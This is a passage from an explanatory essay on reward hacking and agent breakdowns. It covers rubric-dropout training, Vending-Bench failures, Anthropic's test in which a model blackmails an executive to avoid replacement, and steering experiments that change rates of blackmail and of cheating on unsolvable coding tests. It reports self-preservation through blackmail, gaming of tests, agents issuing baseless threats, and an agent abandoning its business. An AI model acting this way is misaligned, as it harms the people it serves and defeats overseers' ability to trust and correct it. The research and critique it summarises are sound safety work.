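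As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same shortened rubric applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward in steps that omit that criterion. The table shows the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600 for different shares of omitted criteria.

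| Model size | Medicine: none | Medicine: about 30% | Medicine: about 50% | Science: none | Science: about 30% | Science: about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Omitting criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria omitted, compared with 21.5 points with none omitted. Omitting 60% gave a slightly worse medical score than omitting none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

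The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues did repeat the 4-billion-parameter model's medical run with half the criteria omitted, and the repeat averaged 23.1%, about the same as with no omissions. The larger gains in science are more convincing, but those runs need repeating too.

Sometimes two criteria are nearly the same, so a trick can still earn reward through one when the other is omitted. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried omitting similar criteria together. This raised the average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in an earlier pair of runs with that model, omitting criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

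Stopping at the peak would have helped more than the remedy did. Without any omissions, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above its late average with the remedy. An engineer can only stop there if a trustworthy second judge shows where the peak is, so the remedy is most useful when such checks are rare or too expensive.

### Robot rewards and unfamiliar objects

Optimisation drives an agent towards answers that a reward model scores wrongly, but a reward can also go wrong when somebody changes the surroundings. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that learns to pack a bag from demonstrations in which a person packs a paintbrush. Its reward may favour paintbrushes when the person meant art supplies, and then give modelling clay an arbitrary score. As with the coin at the end of the level, the training examples fit two different aims, but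 here the ambiguity affects the reward as well as the agent.

GIFT is their method for reusing such a reward without retraining it:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with other ways of moving and writes down what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies".
2. When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides whether it is relevant to that aim.
3. The program treats a relevant object as its closest equivalent from training, so that modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, and any other object as a distraction.
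4. The old reward then scores the robot's possible movements.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with different objects from those in training. They measured how often the reward was higher for whichever of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method in the two harder tasks and 7% better in the two easier ones.

Some test objects were deliberately misleading. A paintbrush has a similar name to a toothbrush and looks like a broomstick, and a paper ring resembles a valuable diamond ring. Methods based on appearance or wording often grouped these objects together. Even the best similarity cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, avoided some mistakes only by making others. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing modelling clay and storing an iPhone.

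This is good evidence that knowing the purpose of a demonstration helps with unfamiliar objects. But the program already had descriptions of every object, and the robot chose between a few prepared movements, so there was little opportunity for over-optimisation. The language model's description of the aim can also be too narrow or too broad, and the method does not yet stop when it is unsure. A robot packing art supplies into a bag might treat a spilled solvent as a distraction and carry on, because the solvent is not an art supply.

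### What each test can detect

Researchers have several ways to look for errors in a reward outside its training data, and each can miss errors that another would find.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a gold model | When true reward starts to fall, and how model size and data affect this | Errors in the gold model itself |
| Shifted test sets | Wrong scores in situations that the testers chose | Situations nobody thought of, and outputs that appear only after optimisation |
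| Searches for high-scoring inputs | Specific inputs that score far too well | Inputs the search did not reach |
| Ensemble disagreement | Inputs for which the training data do not settle the score | Errors that all the models share |
| Fresh human ratings of optimised outputs | Differences between the reward and people's judgement of what the agent now does | Rare outputs, and outputs that fool people |

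Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges, which made it practical to measure true reward thousands of times and fit whole curves. But this method cannot show where the gold model's judgements differ from people's. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, so two of them may differ less than a reward model and a person do.

Shifted test sets need no optimisation and can show which inputs a reward model scores wrongly, as the toothbrush example did. RewardBench and other fixed benchmarks are useful for comparing reward models, but a good score on them can't show what an agent will find after long training. Kwa and colleagues chose their models partly for their benchmark results, but still had to study the tails separately.

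A search can find a bad input that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked how likely an agent was to produce such an input. This check is useful because a flaw thousands of nats away may never matter in training, though it could still matter if somebody else can choose the input. Training a new agent on a frozen reward is another way to search for such flaws.

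An ensemble of reward models requires neither a gold model nor new human ratings. Suppose five reward models score one answer 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.0, and another answer 7, 5, 3, −1 and −2. The averages are 2.0 and 2.4, so an agent that maximises the average chooses the second answer. An agent that maximises the lowest score chooses the first, because its lowest score is 1.9 and the second answer's is −2. Averaging was enough to fix the wild scores in the small grid that McKinney and colleagues studied, but it can still lead an agent to choose an answer that the models score very differently. Neither rule helps if all five models have learned to score long answers higher. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Engineers must also train and run several models.

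Of these tests, only fresh human ratings compare the reward with people's judgements of the agent's actual outputs. They are expensive and can easily miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one output in 10,000, people would need to rate about 30,000 outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, where one answer in a million is bad, they would need to rate about 3 million.

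Human raters can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Raters who judged it again from the same camera angle would probably still have approved.

For an emergency such as a burst tyre, engineers would have to combine these tests by simulating the situation, letting the agent optimise its reward there, and then asking people to rate what it does. The choice of raters would matter, because most drivers may approve of hard braking even when it makes the car spin.

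## Language-model agents under failure and threat

Drivers who approve of braking hard after a tyre bursts are wrong about a fact, and a video of the resulting skid might change their minds. Wei Dai, who has written about what he calls "human safety problems", thinks people's values can also fail in unfamiliar situations.

Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of situations, with a lot of bad behaviour around it, though he used to think they were mostly sensible, with bugs in rare cases. A person might leave this region by suddenly gaining great power, or by hearing an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. If Dai is right, a perfect imitator of people would inherit the fault, and recordings of ordinary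 life would not reveal it.

Dai gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. He asks whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether it helps to save it first if the player never intends to resume it, and whether it would matter if identical creatures were living in another copy. Dai doubts that gut feelings can answer these questions, because nothing like them has come up before. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because the computer might be able to do something far more valuable.

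One commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. If a grand theory of society called for killing a whole class of people, the gut feeling that this is wrong would be the safety check. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. Another commenter thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because people can notice that a situation is strange and think about it. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data.

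Another objection was that a person's values can't be wrong if they are the standard. This is a serious problem for questions like the one about the game, which may have no agreed answer. It matters less in an emergency, because someone who panics and wishes an hour later that she had acted differently has failed by her own standard.

Dai suggested learning from idealised people, such as simulated people who live in a safe, familiar environment and face strange situations only when they are ready. A commenter worried that they would be too removed from real situations to judge them well, citing the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he tried it. The reply was that idealised people could choose to have such experiences too. Nobody can build these simulated people yet, and the discussion included no experiments.

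Language models offer some evidence, though they do more than imitate people. Engineers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to turn them into assistants and agents. If such an agent behaves badly under pressure, the cause may be the text it learned from, the reward it was trained on, or something else.

### The vending machine

Andon Labs's *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a very simple business for months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. It found suppliers with a search engine and ordered stock by email, and GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. A second agent, standing in for an on-site worker, filled the machine, collected the cash and set the prices. The simulation charged $2 a day and used a formula to calculate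 sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

An agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model had five runs. One person also did the task for five hours with the same instructions and tools.

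| Agent | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
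| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the person. In its best run it worked out that sales rise at weekends, which the person did not notice, but in another run it sold nothing. Net worth rose in four of o3-mini's five runs, three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, two of GPT-4o mini's and one of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, so it failed to rise in half of these 20 runs. That is only a rough guide to how often agents broke down, because an agent can lose money without breaking down or break down after making a profit.

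Most breakdowns began on the morning of an expected delivery date given in a supplier's email. The agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the worker to stock the machine, but the delivery was not due until later that day, so the worker reported an error. A person could have waited or checked again in the afternoon, but the agents tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a nonexistent support team, announced that it was closing down, and then reported the program's continuing $2 daily charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the program sent its standard reminder to continue, the agent replied that the business was dead and was now a police matter. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476.

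Other agents failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools to carry them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its payment, although the goods had arrived. It had checked for them only once, before they came. It threatened legal action every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second.

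The person who did the task thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they repeated it. One run cannot establish that, but it suggests that the agents were not accurately copying how an ordinary person runs a shop. They may have been copying others, such as characters in stories or people who write furious complaints.

*Vending-Bench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its results are poor evidence of how often current systems break down. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since extended the test to a full simulated year and added a version in which several agents compete. It also notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The average balance could rise even if a few runs still broke down like the one in which the agent tried to contact the FBI.

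### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns, although language models often get worse as their input gets longer. They compared the day an agent's memory filled with the day its sales stopped, and the correlation across the nine models was only 0.167.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its memory filled. Without it, the correlation in the table is 0.81. But a high correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns either, because agents differ in how many simulated days they get through per message. An agent that uses few messages a day will both fill its memory late and stop selling late.

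On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, when its input was no longer growing. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with more memory, which suggests that long input does some harm, but it still declined with only 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of what it could read.

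These results do not rule out forgetting. Once the memory is full, old messages drop out, and an agent that has not kept good notes may lose track of its suppliers or stock. But the mistake about deliveries does not look like forgetting, because the agents had the right date and were wrong about the time of day.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the financial pressure on GPT-4o mini. When they raised the daily fee to $5, every run ended within 100 days. When they removed the fee, sales did not improve, because the agent tended to keep waiting for the next day instead of working. Financial pressure therefore cannot explain all the failures, at least for this model.

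### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what an agent does when somebody threatens to replace it. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the change was having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him.

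Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) returns to this test with an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so, at least in Anthropic's own tests. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity during the test and measured how this affected the rate of blackmail.

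They first had to find the activity to change. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe the method:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
3. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion, starting from the 50th token.
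4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, and also removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

The result is a vector, a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's internal activity. The "desperate" vector is the pattern that distinguishes stories about desperate characters from stories about other emotions. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activity while it runs.

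Several checks suggest that the vectors track meaning and not just emotional words. In one, a user writes that they have taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, raising it towards a dangerous dose, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

The vectors also affect choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, the model would then choose an activity it had chosen half the time about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

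In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the officer's pleading emails, which shows that the model can represent other people's emotions. The vector became active again as the model wrote its own reasoning, and peaked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. Its activation returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

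Steering tests whether this activity contributes to the behaviour or only accompanies it. Adding "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail above 22%, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail too, perhaps because nervousness normally makes the model hesitate.

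Results were similar in a less dramatic test, in which the researchers gave the model programming tasks it could not complete honestly, such as summing a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked. Adding the "desperate" direction made such cheating more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common.

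When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", cheating increased by the same amount, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Checking an agent's written reasoning for distress would miss these cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors, and warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the emotions it represents internally.

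This is good evidence that the internal pattern contributes to the behaviour, but it is less clear that the pattern represents desperation in particular. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may partly represent urgency or lack of money. Sofroniew and colleagues also expect the vectors to still contain some accidental features of the stories. Steering can also push activity beyond its normal range. In the preference tests, the added pattern was half as large as the model's average activity. The study covers only one model and, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress, does not show that the model feels anything.

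### How consistent are the failures?

An agent that blackmails people in 22% of tests might be pursuing a goal or behaving haphazardly. Hägele and colleagues designed error-incoherence, the share of error due to variation between runs, to distinguish these possibilities. It is easiest to calculate for programming tasks. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability p, and the error is the squared distance from passing every time:

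total error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The first term is the consistent part of the error and the second is the variation. The error-incoherence is the share of the total error due to variation, which is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. With a pass rate of 80%, the total error is 0.20, the variation is 0.16 and the error-incoherence is 0.8. For a set of equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a test that fails in one run will pass in another.

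The same calculation shows why the 22% figure is ambiguous. If the agent blackmails someone in 22% of runs of every scenario, its error-incoherence is 0.78 and its behaviour would look haphazard. If it always does so in 22% of the scenarios and never in the others, its error-incoherence is 0 and its behaviour would look completely consistent. Only repeated runs of each scenario can distinguish the two cases. In a related test, Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, and it answered differently almost every time.

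Harder questions take longer, and this alone might explain why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, offers a different explanation for the variation. A long argument may justify more of the available answers than a short one, whoever is reasoning. The variation would then come from the questions rather than the model. That is plausible for multiple-choice questions, and the experiment can't rule it out.

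Another result makes it doubtful that length itself is the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. It rose sharply only when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a run is already going badly.

Hägele and colleagues compared larger and smaller models on ordinary questions. They also trained models of different sizes to copy, step by step, a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, but their consistent error shrank faster than their variation, so variation made up a larger share of the remaining error. The models worked from their own earlier steps, so the test also involves compounding error.

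Averaging E of o4-mini's answers to science questions divided the variation by about E but left the consistent part of the error unchanged. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it cannot average actions such as sending an email to the FBI, or undo them once taken.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that their measure of incoherence cannot support this conclusion. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. Neither score shows whether the model could pursue a goal against people's interests.

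The objection to the name is correct, and one of the researchers later suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. The objection to the measurements is weaker. Another researcher replied that they were asking what a model's remaining failures look like, not how many there are. But a failure can vary between runs and still be purposeful within each one. For example, an agent that blackmails someone in one run out of five may plan the blackmail carefully.

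Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They expect consistent errors to dominate when the objective is wrong, so their results do not apply to over-optimisation of a faulty reward.

### What could explain the breakdowns

A model that predicts human text needs to represent emotion, because desperate people and characters act differently from calm ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its emotion vectors from its early training on human text. Later training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. The steering experiments link the vectors to blackmail and cheating. Together, these findings are the best evidence that human writing contributes to the behaviour.

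They do not show whether the model draws on accounts of real distress or on fiction. One vending machine run looks like fiction. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages without doing anything useful. It then began to write a story about an agent that stares into a "digital void" and reluctantly checks its inbox. In the story, the agent notices that the delivery email arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. Gemini then stocked the machine and made some sales. A single run cannot show that the story caused the recovery, but the story seems very likely to have come from human writing.

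Researchers could test this explanation directly by training two models on different collections of text, one with far fewer stories of people who lash out when cornered, and then giving both the same later training. Anthropic suggests adding to the training text examples of people who stay calm under pressure, but presents this as future work.

The LessWrong essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers two openly speculative explanations for cheating by newer models. One is that training may teach them never to give up. Suppose a model in training cannot solve a programming task honestly. If the training program includes no simulated user who accepts an admission of failure, admitting failure never earns a reward. Only continued attempts can, so the model learns never to stop. Some training tasks do reward giving up, for example when a file does not exist, but if all of these are short, the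 model may learn to admit failure only on short tasks. The essay has no direct evidence of how companies design these tasks.

This explanation fits the programming results better than the vending-machine results. The agent that wrote to the FBI refused to continue while it still had nearly all its money, so it did not persist regardless of the consequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku persisted in making threats but not in running its business.

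The other explanation combines reward with emotion. Models learn most from tasks they usually fail, such as those they fail in a single attempt but solve at least once in 64. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If repeated failure activates the "desperate" pattern, that pattern will often be active in the rare successful attempts too, and the reward may strengthen it along with the correct solution. Training could then make cheating more likely even if it never rewarded cheating.

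The essay supports this with an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write code to suit incorrect tests, then collected its answers to programming problems. They removed every answer containing such code and trained a model on the rest, without that instruction. The new model still cheated far more than usual, which shows that a model can pick up a tendency to cheat from answers that contain no cheating. But the support is indirect, because the researchers trained the model on examples rather than by reward and did not measure emotion vectors.

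A commenter doubted that "desperation" is the problem, because any intelligent system should try unusual methods when the usual ones fail, and instead blamed what the model is willing to try. Another replied that unusual methods make sense only when the task is important enough, and that it is often better to ask the user. According to the essay, a small group could probably find the cause in a month or two by reading 10% or 20% of a company's training tasks. That estimate seems optimistic, but reading the tasks would be a far more direct test than anything outsiders can do now.

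Agents may also fail because they lose track of what they are doing in a long task. This explanation is strongest for the vending machine, where on average every model eventually stopped selling. It is weakest for the blackmail test, where the agent only has to read some emails, not remember months of business. The steering experiments separate this explanation from the emotional one, because adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating without shortening the task or giving the model more memory. Nobody appears to have tried this on an agent running a vending machine. If "calm" stopped that agent from abandoning its business after misreading a delivery, memory would be a much less likely cause.

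The blackmail scenario is contrived. The threat, the affair and the deadline all arrive in the same inbox, and a reader of thrillers would expect blackmail. The model may be continuing the story in the most natural way, and might not resort to blackmail in a real office. Steering the model toward desperation cannot settle this, because a desperate character in a thriller is also more likely to resort to blackmail. The low blackmail rate in the released version is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave better under threat in general or only in scenarios that resemble this one.

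The steering results on programming are more relevant to everyday use than the results on blackmail, although blackmail attracts more attention. An agent doing real work could easily face a faulty test that it cannot pass honestly. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of a well-known programming benchmark, in which 18.8% of the tasks examined had tests for features that the instructions never mentioned.
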